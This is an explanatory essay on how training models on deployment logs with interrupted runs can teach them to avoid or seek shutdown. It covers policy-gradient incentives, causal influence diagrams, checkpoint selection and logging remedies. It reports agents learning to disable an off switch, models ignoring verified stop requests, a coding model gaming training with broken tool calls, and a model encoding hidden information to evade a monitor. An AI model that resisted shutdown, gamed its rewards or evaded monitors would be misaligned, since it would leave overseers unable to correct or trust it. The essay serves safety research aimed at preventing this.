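# Training on deployment logs without teaching a model to avoid or seek shutdown

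## How a shutdown in the logs becomes a cost in training

Some companies that deploy AI models train the next version on deployment logs, which record what the model saw, what it did and what reward it received. A log consists of trajectories, each of which is the sequence of states, actions and rewards from one attempt at a task. A completed trajectory runs to the natural end of the task. An interrupted trajectory ends early because a person or an automatic system stopped the model, perhaps for maintenance or because the work was going badly. Depending on how the training team handles interrupted trajectories, training can teach the model to avoid shutdown, to seek it, or to be neutral about it.

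### The loop and the update

A team deploys a model, records its runs and turns the outcomes into rewards. A training job then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. The team deploys the new model, and its runs fill the next log. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026), by contrast, describes a standard practice of training a model once and discarding the experience it gathers in use. But the software company Cursor turns user reactions to its coding model into rewards and ships a retrained version as often as every five hours, according to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*.

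The usual training rule for such a loop is the policy gradient. Cursor uses one, with several attempts at each prompt, when it trains the same line of models in simulated coding sessions, as Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains. Its description of the live loop gives no formula, though a rule of the same family is the natural guess. In the form that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) builds on, the change in the weights is

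$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \sum_{t} \,(G_t - b)\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the model takes action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$. The gradient term is the direction in which to move the weights to make that action more likely. The return $G_t$ is the total reward from step $t$ onwards. Language model training usually doesn't discount later rewards, and the examples below don't either. The baseline $b$ is a reference return, in the simplest case the average over the batch. The difference $G_t - b$ is called the advantage. The update makes the action more likely when the advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative.

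Suppose a task needs $T$ steps and somebody stops the model after step $k$. The rewards from step $k+1$ to step $T$ never arrive, so the return of every earlier action falls by their sum. If that sum is positive, the advantage of those actions falls too, and the update makes them less likely than it would have without the stop. In language-model training, the whole reward often comes at the end of the task, so a stop at any earlier point loses all of it. Algorithms without a separate model for estimating value give every token in a run the same advantage, so a stop at the fortieth step counts against the first step as much as against the fortieth, whether or not either contributed to the stop.

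Subtracting a baseline does not change the gap between completed and interrupted trajectories that start from the same situation, because it takes the same amount off both. This kind of loss is a gradient-visible cost, which means a loss of reward, weight or value that is caused by shutdown and changes the direction of a training update.

Whether training teaches a model to avoid or seek shutdown depends on the return it would have received by continuing. As Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) point out in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, if a shutdown means a return of 0, an agent that expects a positive future return gains by preventing the shutdown, and an agent that expects a negative one gains by causing it. The agent has nothing to gain either way only if its expected return is exactly zero. Negative returns are plausible because penalties for length or bad work are common in practice, and a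 model heading for a penalty does better if its run stops being counted before the penalty applies. Cursor's model learned to do something similar by deliberately making broken tool calls, which the company had been discarding from the training data.

### No motive required

None of this requires the model to want to stay switched on. Leike and colleagues showed this with an agent that moves around a small grid representing a warehouse. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for every step. The direct route runs through a corridor cell where, half the time, an interruption holds the agent in place until the episode ends, so it keeps losing 1 point per step and never earns the 50. A button off the direct route disables the interruption, but reaching it takes extra steps.

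The researchers trained an agent called A2C on this grid with a policy-gradient method, and it learned to make the detour and step on the button. Its network had two hidden layers of 100 units each. It is hard to credit a network of that size with a wish to survive, and there is no need to, since the runs with the detour simply had higher returns on average. (A second agent, Rainbow, ignored the button. It used an off-policy rule, one that learns about one policy from actions that another policy chose.)

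*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) makes a separate and better-known argument that does involve something like a motive. It argues that an agent pursuing almost any goal has reason to prevent its own shutdown, because it can achieve more of the goal if it keeps running. That argument is about an agent that plans, but the policy gradient can produce the same behaviour in an agent that does not plan, provided that some of the logged runs contain the behaviour. If the agent never touches the button in any run, the update has nothing to reinforce, and the incentive in the training objective has no effect until the agent does.

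When a model avoids shutdown, the behaviour alone doesn't show which route led to it. In *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), a small language model chooses between KEEP and STOP in invented shutdown scenarios. The study counts a KEEP answer as behaviour that resembles self-preservation, and explicitly not as proof of such an objective or intention. A training team can still inspect the incentive in its own pipeline without settling what the model wants, if anything.

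### The goal: neither preventing nor seeking

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) sets out the standard goal for training, which is that an agent should learn neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them. Orseau and Armstrong reason that the reward function describes the task and the operator's interventions lie outside it, so the agent should learn to act as if it will never be interrupted again.

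This assumes that the reward function is right for the task. It also suits sudden stops better than announced ones. If the operator switches a robot off every night at 2 a.m., Orseau and Armstrong want the robot to put its work in order beforehand, and they suspect that this needs a different solution. A more serious limitation here is that they proved their results for other kinds of learning algorithm and left open the case of policy search, the family that includes the policy gradient.

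A model should not avoid shutdown, because an operator who cannot stop it cannot cut short its mistakes. Seeking shutdown can be even more dangerous, because people press the shutdown button when a model misbehaves. A model that gains from shutdown and cannot reach the button itself therefore has a reason to do harm until somebody presses it. Soares and colleagues consider an agent that earns one kind of payoff if nobody presses the button and a fixed payoff for shutting down if somebody does. They prove that the agent will give something up to make the press less likely if the fixed payoff is too low, and to make the press more likely if it is too high. Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, calls an agent that could leave the button alone shutdown-averse if it reliably tries to prevent the press, and shutdown-seeking if it reliably tries to cause it.

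Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops the ban on causing shutdown requests because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage its own shutdown. That seems right for such an agent, but it does little to justify a training pipeline that rewards shutdown, because a reward for stopping early applies to every run with poor prospects, dangerous or not. The model would learn to get itself stopped when a task looked hard. A team that wants a model to ask for a halt when it sees danger can reward that directly.

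Neutrality also differs from obedience. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) defines an obedient agent as one that shuts down with probability 1 if a human requests it. Neutrality concerns whether the model, before any request, steers towards or away from situations in which requests come. Neither property guarantees the other. Carey and Everitt note that an agent indifferent to shutdown may have no incentive to keep the shutdown apparatus working, or to avoid creating helper agents that ignore stop requests. A model can also comply with every stop order it receives and still have learned to avoid the kind of work that leads to them.

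*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) measured directly whether models obey stop requests. It inserted the requests into recorded runs of software work and gave seven current models a tool for checking that they came from the authorised operator. Over 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the source of the runs. Some confirmed that the request was genuine and carried on anyway, often giving the reason that the task came first. Models can also comply too readily. In separate runs without the checking tool, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 fake requests that the researchers had hidden in files and query results. These figures matter to anyone deploying the models, but because they measure how finished models respond to an order, they provide little evidence about whether a given treatment of the logs rewards avoiding the order in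 the first place.

### A warehouse robot, in two versions

Orseau and Armstrong illustrate the problem with a robot that can either stay inside a warehouse and sort boxes, for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and fetch boxes, for a reward of 1. Fetching has the higher reward because it is more important. But it rains half the time, and when it rains the operator shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so the reward for that trip is 0. The average reward for going outside is therefore 0.5, and the robot learns to stay in.

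Suppose a log contains 500 inside trips and 500 outside trips, and it rained on 250 of the outside trips. The log is untreated, meaning that the team trains on it as it stands and each interrupted trajectory keeps the reward it had when it was stopped, here 0. The baseline is the average return over all 1,000 trips, which is 0.55. Inside trips then have an advantage of +0.05. Dry outside trips have +0.45 and interrupted ones have −0.55, so the average for going outside is −0.05. The update therefore shifts the robot towards sorting boxes. Without the shutdowns, every outside trip would have earned 1 and the baseline would have been 0.8. Going outside would have had an advantage of +0.2 and staying in −0.2, so the shutdowns reversed the direction of training.

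The loop then makes the damage harder to see, because the retrained robot goes out less and the next log contains fewer outside trips and fewer shutdowns. A team that tracked only the number of interventions would mistake this for progress. The robot would still be obedient, since it stops every time the operator stops it.

As long as the operator keeps stopping the robot in the rain, the values it has learned are accurate, since an outside trip brings in 0.5 on average and sorting brings in 0.6. Orseau and Armstrong concede that the policy that collects the most reward under continuing interruptions is, in general, one that avoids interruptions, which is why they do not want the agent to converge on it. In this example, neutrality gives up 0.1 of collected reward per trip. In return, the operator gets a robot that does the more important job whenever the weather allows and has nothing to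 gain from tampering with the switch.

That last gain is worth measuring on its own. The value of disabling the switch is the amount by which the training objective would rise if the model made shutdown impossible:

$$\text{value of disabling} = J(\text{no shutdown possible}) - J(\text{shutdown possible})$$

where $J$ is the average return that the training procedure credits to the model. A positive value is an incentive to avoid shutdown and a negative value an incentive to seek it. Zero is neutrality. In the warehouse the figure is per outside trip, with the choice of job held fixed. For the untreated rain log it is 1 − 0.5 = +0.5. A robot trained on this log would gain from any method of disabling the switch that cost it less than half a unit of reward per trip.

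Rain is unrelated to how well the robot is working, but many real shutdowns happen because an operator sees a run going wrong. A shutdown is informative if its occurrence is evidence of how well the work was going, a distinction that the statistical theory of missing data makes precise. The fault version of the example, constructed for this text, has informative shutdowns. The rewards for the two jobs are the same as before, but half the outside trips develop a fault and would earn 0 even if nobody intervened. The operator stops 90% of the faulty trips and no others. Of 500 outside trips, 250 are sound and earn 1 each, 225 are faulty and stopped by the operator, and 25 are faulty but run to the end and earn 0.

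| | Rain version | Fault version |
|---|---|---|
| Inside trips, earning 0.6 each | 500 | 500 |
| Outside trips completed, earning 1 | 250 | 250 |
| Outside trips completed, earning 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Outside trips interrupted, earning 0 | 250 | 225 |
| Average outside return in the untreated log | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average outside return if nobody could stop the robot | 1 | 0.5 |
| Value of disabling the switch, untreated log | +0.5 | 0 |

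In the fault version, the shutdowns don't reduce the value of the robot's trips, because the trips they ended were already worthless. The true value of an outside trip is 0.5 and that of sorting boxes is 0.6, so the robot is right to stay inside.

The two logs contain the same rewards: 500 trips at 0.6, 250 at 1 and 250 at 0. An uncorrected policy gradient therefore makes the same update in both versions, although the update is right in only one of them. A training team can't tell from the rewards alone which version produced its log.

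The following sections test each design on both versions, checking whether it removes the incentive and how much it reduces the quality of the data. The rain version exposes designs that leave the robot with a reason to avoid shutdown, and the fault version exposes the opposite error. For example, a treatment that raised the outside average to 1 in both logs would fix the rain robot's behavior, but it would also send the faulty robot on trips worth 0.5 when it could get 0.6 indoors. If the treatment raised the average by counting stopped trips as successes, a faulty robot would do better by getting itself stopped than by carrying on.

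## Tracing the incentive through the training setup

A team could restore the reward the robot lost on its trips because of rain and still train it to stay indoors, because shutdowns also affect which trajectories enter the training batch, the training job's estimate of future reward in each situation, and which version of the model the team deploys next. The team can look for all of these effects before it picks a remedy by drawing a causal influence diagram, which shows what depends on what in a decision problem.

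### Drawing the diagram

A diagram consists of nodes and arrows, and the arrows never form a loop. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) explains the convention. A square node is a decision, and a diamond is a utility, the quantity to maximise. Round nodes, called chance nodes, stand for everything else. A solid arrow means that the first node may causally influence the second. A dotted arrow into a decision, called an information link, shows what the decision can take into account. The arrows carry no numbers, so the size of an effect has to be determined separately.

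In the diagram for the rain version of the warehouse, the choice of job is the square, the weather and the shutdown are circles, and the reward is the diamond. Solid arrows run from the job and the weather to the shutdown, because the operator intervenes only when the robot is outside in the rain. Solid arrows also run from the job and the shutdown to the reward. No dotted arrow runs from the weather to the job, because the robot picks a job before it can observe the weather.

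For a whole training pipeline, the square can stand for the policy, the complete rule by which the model acts. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) note in *Agent Incentives* that a diagram with one decision is enough for this. The diagram then shows where training leads if it raises the score.

The causal structure that a learning algorithm optimises can differ from the structure of the environment that produces its data, so a team has to be careful about which one it draws. Langlois and Everitt (2021) draw the first in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*. In the warehouse, a shutdown always ends the trip and loses the reward. But if the training job gives every outside trip a score of 1 whether or not the operator stopped it, the diagram of the training has no arrow from shutdown to score, even though the operator still carries the robot inside. A team can therefore remove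 an arrow by changing its code, without changing the warehouse.

### Two kinds of incentive

An instrumental control incentive exists on a variable when the decision's influence on that variable matters for the utility. In the notation of Everitt and colleagues, let $U$ be the total utility and let $U_{X_d}$ be the utility if the variable $X$ took the value it would have had under some decision $d$, while everything else followed the decision actually made. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy,

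$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d} \mid \text{observations}] \neq \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{observations}]$$

With the untreated rain log, the best policy stays in and gets an average reward of 0.6. If the operator stopped the sorting as often as outside trips, which is half the time, and a stopped sorting job got no reward, that policy's average would fall to 0.3. This difference shows that the incentive exists.

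The graphical criterion does not require these numbers. A diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$, meaning that at least one choice of numbers would produce the incentive, if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to a utility node.

A response incentive exists on a variable if changing that variable would change the decision of every optimal policy in at least some circumstances. To check for one, we delete the dotted arrows from observations that carry no useful information about the utility once the other observations are known. The diagram admits a response incentive on $X$ if and only if a directed path from $X$ to the decision remains.

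That path can be indirect. Everitt and colleagues describe a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In their example, race influences which school a student attends, and the school influences the student's grades. The predictor therefore has a response incentive on race, even though race is not one of its inputs. It has no response incentive on gender, which is an input but doesn't help predict grades.

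A model trained on logs may never see a record of the operator's rule for stopping runs, but the rule affects the logged rewards, so the diagram here also needs a dotted arrow from the stopping rule to the policy. Suppose the warehouse operator stops a share $p$ of outside trips. Going outside then earns $1-p$ on average, and a robot trained on the untreated log learns to go out if $p$ is below 0.4 and to stay in if it is above. A neutral training procedure would produce the same choice of job for every $p$.

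Some response incentives are welcome. Everitt and colleagues mention that designers may want a system to have an incentive to respond to its shutdown button, so that it stops when asked. This kind of obedience is compatible with neutrality about shutdown.

Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways of getting around an intervention. With an adversarial state incentive, training favours policies that steer the world towards states where interventions constrain them less, for example by hiding from oversight or disabling an off switch. With an adversarial policy incentive, training shapes the policy itself so that it does not trigger the intervention. A network might come to look interpretable to an overseer when it isn't.

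A reader can tell the policy incentive from the state incentive on a diagram by tracing two paths from the stopping rule to the same reward, one through the policy and one that avoids it. The diagram admits the policy incentive if the paths meet before the one through the policy reaches any state of the world, and the state incentive if they meet at a state or later. A coding model whose monitor reads its plans before letting it act could have both incentives. A team that checked only for tampering with the switch would miss a model that had learned to write reassuring plans.

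### Leaving a path out of the objective

Once a team has found an unwanted path, it can try to train on an objective that leaves the path out. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) developed this idea in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* for parts of the environment they call delicate, meaning hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. Shutdown seems to qualify, because it would be hard to specify the right number of shutdowns and a model can do a good deal to change how often it is shut down.

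The method starts from a default action. The designer works out what value the delicate variable would take under that action, then computes the return of each candidate action with the variable held at that value. An action's effects then count only if they reach the reward by paths that don't pass through the delicate variable.

In one of their examples, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person is blocking the short path. Ordinary training teaches the agent to push the person into the river, because the short path earns a reward of 10 and the long one earns 1. If the objective holds the person's position fixed, the agent takes the long path. But if the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. So the agent still adapts to changes in the delicate variable, here the person's position, but no longer has a reason to cause them.

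If the default in the warehouse is to stay inside, the operator never stops the robot. With shutdown held at that value, sorting earns 0.6 and fetching earns 1. If the default is to go outside, the robot stops on rainy trips whatever it is doing, so sorting earns 0.3 and fetching earns 0.5. Under both defaults, fetching earns more than sorting and disabling the switch has zero value, because nothing the robot does can change the shutdowns that enter its score.

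Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to set the held value: simulate a policy that the designer trusts, write a rule for how the variable would develop by itself, or freeze it where it is. With all three, the value must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, or the incentive returns. Carey and Everitt classify causal indifference as an objective of this kind. It scores the agent with the shutdown instruction set from outside. This removes the agent's incentive to influence the instruction, but gives it no reason to keep the human properly informed.

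In practice, the designer has to know what a stopped trip would have earned, which the logged rewards do not show. Farquhar and colleagues concede that, in general, experiments alone cannot identify these path-specific effects beyond a single time step. The designer therefore needs a simulator or further assumptions, such as that rain is unrelated to how well the robot was working.

### Four routes to the next model

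A pipeline that trains on deployment logs has more nodes than the warehouse diagram, but the part that matters for shutdown is small:

```
policy -> run -> shutdown -> logged reward   -> training score
                          -> batch weight    -> training score
                          -> value estimates -> training score
                          -> live metrics    -> selection score
```

In the diagram, the policy is a square, the two scores are diamonds, and everything between them is round. The diagram omits the stopping rule, which has a solid arrow into shutdown and a dotted one into the policy. It also omits the arrows for the run's direct effects on rewards and metrics. Gradient updates raise the training score, while the team uses the selection score to choose which checkpoint, or saved copy of the weights, to deploy. Because different procedures raise the two scores, the diagram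 has to be read once for each. All four lines run from the decision through shutdown to a utility, so each allows for an instrumental control incentive on shutdown.

In the warehouse example so far, the incentive has come through the logged reward. In the untreated rain log, this reward accounts for the whole +0.5 that the robot would gain from disabling the switch.

The batch weight matters because few teams train on everything they log. They filter out broken runs, and a filter that drops interrupted trajectories gives those trajectories a weight of zero. A model facing a penalty could then avoid it by getting itself stopped, much as Cursor's model avoided penalties by making broken tool calls.

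In the rain version, however, this route does little harm. The 250 outside trips left after filtering average 1, the same as all 500 would have without shutdowns. The robot gains nothing by being stopped, although the team loses half its evidence about going outside. In the fault version, the filter removes mostly failures, so being stopped can improve the robot's record.

Value estimates can lower the credit an action gets because of past shutdowns, even when the current batch contains none. Many algorithms train a second network, the critic, to predict the return from each state. They can then credit an action with its immediate reward plus the critic's prediction for the next state, which is called bootstrapping. A critic fitted to the untreated rain log predicts 0.5 for the state just outside the warehouse door. If the team drops every interrupted trip from the policy update but keeps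 this critic, stepping outside still gets a credit of 0.5, compared with 0.6 for sorting, so the robot stays inside.

If the robot disabled the switch, the critic's prediction would rise only after the team refitted the critic on a later log, so the reward for tampering would be delayed. The pressure to avoid places where shutdowns used to happen, however, is present from the start.

Algorithms without a critic avoid that problem but still need a baseline. If the team masks the 250 stopped trips but leaves their zeros in the average, the baseline stays at 0.55 even though the remaining 750 trips average 0.73. Sorting then keeps an advantage of 0.05, so the update reinforces sorting as well as fetching. It reinforces fetching more strongly, so this fault is milder than a bad critic.

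### Choosing a checkpoint

The route through live metrics is easy to overlook because it involves no gradient. Cursor runs each updated checkpoint through a set of evaluations, including its own CursorBench, and deploys it if the results are good. This step is also optimisation because it keeps some sets of weights and rejects others.

Whether shutdowns affect the choice of checkpoint depends on the metric. They don't affect a fixed benchmark on which nobody interrupts the model, but they may well affect a metric from live use. Jackson and colleagues report that the live training loop made the model's edits persist 2.28% more often and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. A session that somebody stops halfway leaves fewer edits to keep, so a team that chose checkpoints by numbers like these would be selecting partly for not being stopped. There is no sign in Cursor's account that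 this has happened there.

Suppose the warehouse team has treated its training loss perfectly and has two checkpoints, one that always fetches and one that always sorts. It tests each for a week in ordinary weather. The fetching robot averages 0.5 and completes half its trips, while the sorting robot averages 0.6 and completes all of them. The team deploys the sorter on either metric. A third checkpoint that fetched boxes and had learned to jam the switch would average close to 1 and beat both. The value of disabling the switch is therefore +0.5 in the selection score, as large as it was in the untreated log.

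A loss mask cannot cut the path from the policy through shutdown and live metrics to the selection score, because that path does not pass through the training loss. A mask multiplies a trajectory's term in the training loss by zero, so it changes only what goes into the training score. To cut the path, the team has to change the metric or the conditions under which they measure it.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed that selection can bring back an incentive that the training rule had hidden. They trained simple learners on a repeated game in which cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next step's reward by a full point. The training rule counted only the current reward, so the learners should have defected, and under that rule alone they almost always did. The researchers then added population-based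 training, an outer loop that periodically replaces the worst fifth of the learners with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often came to cooperate, although the rule inside each learner had not changed. Larger populations and more frequent selection made cooperation more likely.

Cooperation appeared even when selection was based on a single step. The researchers' explanation is that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated just before and is already benefiting. A short trial may therefore protect less than it seems to, because a checkpoint that jammed the switch before the trial would start with an advantage.

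These learners were tiny, with a single adjustable number in the game experiment, and the population method applies far stronger selection than a team comparing two checkpoints. Such a comparison provides at most one bit of information, far less than a gradient computed from billions of tokens. But a loop that ships every few hours makes the comparison many times a week, and each choice keeps or discards a whole set of weights, along with any trick it contains. Langlois and Everitt also give a theoretical reason for concern, which is that methods that use only a policy's total observed reward, as this selection does, allow both the state incentive and the policy incentive.

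One of two remedies with some experimental support is to move learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefits the next. When Krueger and colleagues tried this, cooperation in the game fell to nearly the level without selection in most settings, but the method did not work well in a simulated news recommender. It would probably help when a jammed switch stays jammed, but not when a checkpoint avoids shutdown anew on every run.

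Farquhar and colleagues instead changed the selection score. Using a version of the same recommender, they scored each system as if its recommendations had not changed its users' preferences. Preferences drifted more slowly, accuracy barely fell, and training took less than 15% longer. The equivalent for shutdown is to compare checkpoints in a simulator where nobody stops them. The fetching robot would then score 1 against 0.6 in the rain version and 0.5 against 0.6 in the fault version. Both rankings are correct, but the method requires a simulator that reproduces the faults.

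### Which arrow each design removes

The main designs for treating interrupted trajectories act on different arrows into the training score.

| Design | Effect on the diagram | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting or masking interrupted trajectories | Keeps their logged reward out of the training score | Makes the batch weight depend on shutdown |
| Reweighting completed trajectories | Offsets the effect of shutdown on batch weight by counting similar completed runs more | Relies on knowing the stop probabilities |
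| Off-policy learning | Removes the arrows from shutdown to reward and to value estimates by estimating returns as if the model had carried on | Relies on the estimates |
| Paying compensation | Cancels the effect of shutdown on reward with a payment for what the run would have earned | Relies on the size of the payment |
| Comparing only trajectories of the same length | Stops a run's length from affecting its rank, since short runs never compete with long ones | Shutdown can still affect which runs of each length get logged |

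None of these designs changes the arrow from live metrics to the selection score. In the rain version, a team could apply any of them correctly and still deploy the sorting robot.

### Limits of the method

The criteria find only possible incentives. As Everitt and colleagues stress in their work on reward tampering, a diagram can establish that an incentive is absent but not that one is present, because a variable need not depend on every variable with an arrow to it. It also can't rank incentives by strength, so a path that is present still has to be measured. Both untreated warehouse logs have an arrow from shutdown to reward, yet disabling the switch is worth +0.5 in the rain version and 0 in the fault version. Compensation of exactly the right size also leaves the arrow in the diagram, even though the robot can then gain nothing through it.

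The answer also depends on whether the team has drawn every arrow in its diagram of the training setup. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested a training method that rewards each step only for its immediate result and an overseer's approval. In theory, this removes the incentive to control anything that happens later. In one task, a language model first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to pass on the nationality in a way that evaded a monitor, but the new method did not.

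The researchers then based the approval on how the loan decision turned out when a frozen copy of a model finished the task. The model being trained again encoded the nationality in the tone of the summary. The approval now depended on later outcomes, which restored the causal link that the method was supposed to remove. Something similar could happen in log training if a team used a reward model fitted to old records that counted stopped runs as bad. Past shutdowns would then lower the reward of new runs that nobody had stopped.

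Log training is also hard to fit into the formalism. The pipeline is a loop, since each model's runs feed the next model's training, but the diagram may not contain loops, so the team has to draw successive rounds side by side. Everitt and colleagues analysed agents that learn while deployed. They left the details of training on previously gathered data to later work, though they expected many of their results to carry over.

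Finally, the diagram covers only the incentives of the training step it depicts. The method in *MONA* removes the incentive from reinforcement learning, but Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a "character" from another part of its training may pursue strategies that its rewards do not encourage. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* uses a wider causal graph, in which selection favours a pattern of thinking to the extent that the actions it leads to give it influence in deployment. It also allows for prior tendencies that make some patterns more likely from the start.

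*Physics of RL* formally describes how training on varied tasks might favour broadly useful patterns such as seeking reward. A model that had learned such a pattern elsewhere might avoid shutdown because it expected to lose reward. This could happen even if the log training did not penalize being stopped, because a neutral update would not remove the tendency.

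## Recording shutdowns and sorting them by cause

The rain and fault logs contain identical rewards, so a team can tell them apart only with a record of why each trip stopped and what the robot was doing at the time. The team has to collect most of this information while the model is running, because little of it can be reconstructed afterwards.

### What to log

| Record | What it is for |
|---|---|
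| The action the model proposed and the action executed | Keeps an operator's corrections from counting as the model's own choices |
| Log-probability of the proposed action under the deployed model | Lets a later model, which would act differently, still learn from the run |
| State at the cut | Lets the team estimate what the rest of the run would have earned |
| Who or what stopped the run, when, and the stated reason | Separates stops aimed at bad work from all others |
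| Stop probability at every step, including steps where nobody intervened | Shows which kinds of run are scarce among the completed ones |
| Whether the model had notice, and in what words | Separates reactions to a stop order from ordinary work |

Proposed and executed actions differ whenever an operator takes over the controls. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025), a method for teaching robots from human corrections, stores the state, the robot's action, the human's action if there was one, and the next state at every time step. If a log had only one action field, a safety driver's last-second swerve would look like good driving by the model.

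The log-probability has to come from the exact version of the model that acted. A team that ships a new checkpoint every few hours may not have the old weights later, so it is safer to save the log-probability when the model acts.

The state at the cut is easy to leave out, because the end of the record looks like the end of the task. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, explain what goes wrong. A team can mark a stop as a termination, which means that no further reward was available, or as a truncation, which means only that the record ends there. The choice changes the value that the critic learns to predict for the last step:

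$$\text{termination: } r \qquad\qquad \text{truncation: } r + \gamma V(s')$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the last step, $s'$ is the state at the cut, $V$ is the critic's estimate of future reward, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The researchers fine-tuned a policy for a simulated moon lander with the reward for interventions set to zero and the interventions marked as terminations. The policy should have stayed the same, since it had nothing new to learn. Instead, it learned to avoid interventions because losing the future reward was enough of a penalty, and its success rate collapsed. Truncation avoids this penalty, but only if the critic's estimates don't already include losses from earlier shutdowns.

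A single "interrupted" flag would mix very different events. Darwin AI's *How Much Freedom Do We Give AI Agents* summarises a study by the AI company Anthropic of how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. In 32% of cases, people interrupted to supply missing technical context, in 17% because the agent seemed slow or stuck, and in 7% because they had enough help to continue on their own. Only the 17% are plainly complaints about the work, and the 7% may well be successes. A short menu shown when the user stops the agent would let them record the reason in a few seconds.

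The time of a stop only roughly indicates which action caused it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *GAINS*, had two operators watch 100 videos of robot failures five times each and mark when they would intervene. More than half of the interventions differed by over 10 frames, or a third of a second, between viewings. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 100 frames. It therefore helps to record when operators pressed the button and also ask them what they were reacting to.

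The chance of a stop also depends on who is supervising. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users let the agent work longer without approving each step, but interrupt more often during complex tasks. In Korkmaz and Bıyık's model, a person steps in when the benefit of acting themselves, compared with what they expect the robot to do, outweighs the effort of taking over. That expectation can be out of date, so a supervisor may keep stopping a retrained model for its predecessor's mistakes. The log should therefore identify the supervisor and the model version. The team can schedule maintenance and other planned stops at random times and record the exact probability of a stop, so it doesn't have to be estimated.

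The log should show when the model was warned of a shutdown, because a model that knows a stop is coming may rightly change what it does, like the robot that puts its work in order before its nightly switch-off. Without the time of the warning, training will treat those last minutes of tidying up as normal work. The log should also include the warning's wording, if only so that the team can compare its logs with tests such as ShutdownMod, which used six shutdown prompts.

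### Three kinds of missing data

When somebody stops a run, the rest of it is missing data. Statisticians classify missing data by what determines whether a value goes missing.

Data are missing completely at random if the chance of a stop at each step depends on nothing about the run. For example, a hosting company that restarts its servers for a security patch cuts off whatever coding sessions are open. Even then, the completed runs are not a fair sample, because longer runs are more likely to be interrupted. If each step carries a 1% risk, restarts cut off about 10% of ten-step runs and 63% of hundred-step runs.

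Data are missing at random if the chance of a stop depends only on what the log had already recorded. The name is confusing because such stops can be entirely predictable. For example, if a monitor halts an agent after its third failed tool call, the data lost to that stop are missing at random as long as the log contains the tool calls.

Data are missing not at random if the stop depends on something unrecorded that is also related to how the run would have gone. For example, a user might watch a web page while an agent codes it, and stop the agent because the layout looks broken. If the log contains the code but no image of the page, it omits what the user reacted to.

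Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data*, state the condition for data missing at random as follows, for a run still going at step $t$:

$$\eta_{t+1} \perp (R_{t+1}, S_{t+1}) \mid \text{everything recorded up to and including action } A_t$$

The indicator $\eta_{t+1}$ is 1 if the run continues and 0 if it stops, $R_{t+1}$ and $S_{t+1}$ are the next reward and state, and $\perp$ means "is independent of". If we know the recorded history, also knowing that the run stopped should not help us predict what would have happened next.

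The rain version meets this condition. The operator stops only outside trips, and the log records the job. Whether the operator stops an outside trip depends on the weather, which doesn't affect what the trip would have earned. The condition therefore holds even if nobody logs the weather, and the 250 completed outside trips give the right average of 1.

In the fault version, the data are missing not at random if the log doesn't record faults. The completed outside trips then average 250/275, or 0.91, when the true average is 0.5. If a sensor instead records on every trip whether there is a fault, before the operator reacts, the data are missing at random. In the log, half the trips are faulty, completed faulty trips earned 0 and sound ones earned 1, which gives the correct average of 0.5. An informative shutdown can therefore leave the estimate unbiased, as long as the log contains the information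 that prompted it.

The team has to use the sensor reading, because the plain average over completed trips is still 0.91. It can average within each group, as here, or use inverse-probability weighting, which counts a completed trip more heavily if similar trips were often stopped.

Wang and colleagues prove a related result for runs of many steps. If the missing steps are missing at random, an estimate of a policy's value from only the recorded steps approaches the true value as the data grow. Otherwise, the estimate can be biased. Their estimator assumes that the recorded state contains everything relevant to the future. It uses every recorded step, including those from interrupted runs, so the theorem does not justify averaging only the completed runs.

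They tested this on simulated runs of ten steps in which higher rewards made a run more likely to end. With 500 runs, the average bias was −0.03 when the chance of ending depended on the previous, recorded reward, and −0.60 when it depended on the missing reward. In the second case, doubling the number of runs left the bias at −0.61 and made the 95% confidence intervals more misleading, as they contained the true value only 82% of the time, down from 90%.

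No test on the observed data alone can show whether data are missing at random. A team has to argue the point from what it knows about how stops happen, and the recorded reasons are mainly useful as evidence for that argument. Wang and colleagues also use a shadow variable, a recorded quantity that is related to the unseen outcome but has no further connection with the stop once that outcome is taken into account. For a coding agent, this might be a test suite result that the user never saw.

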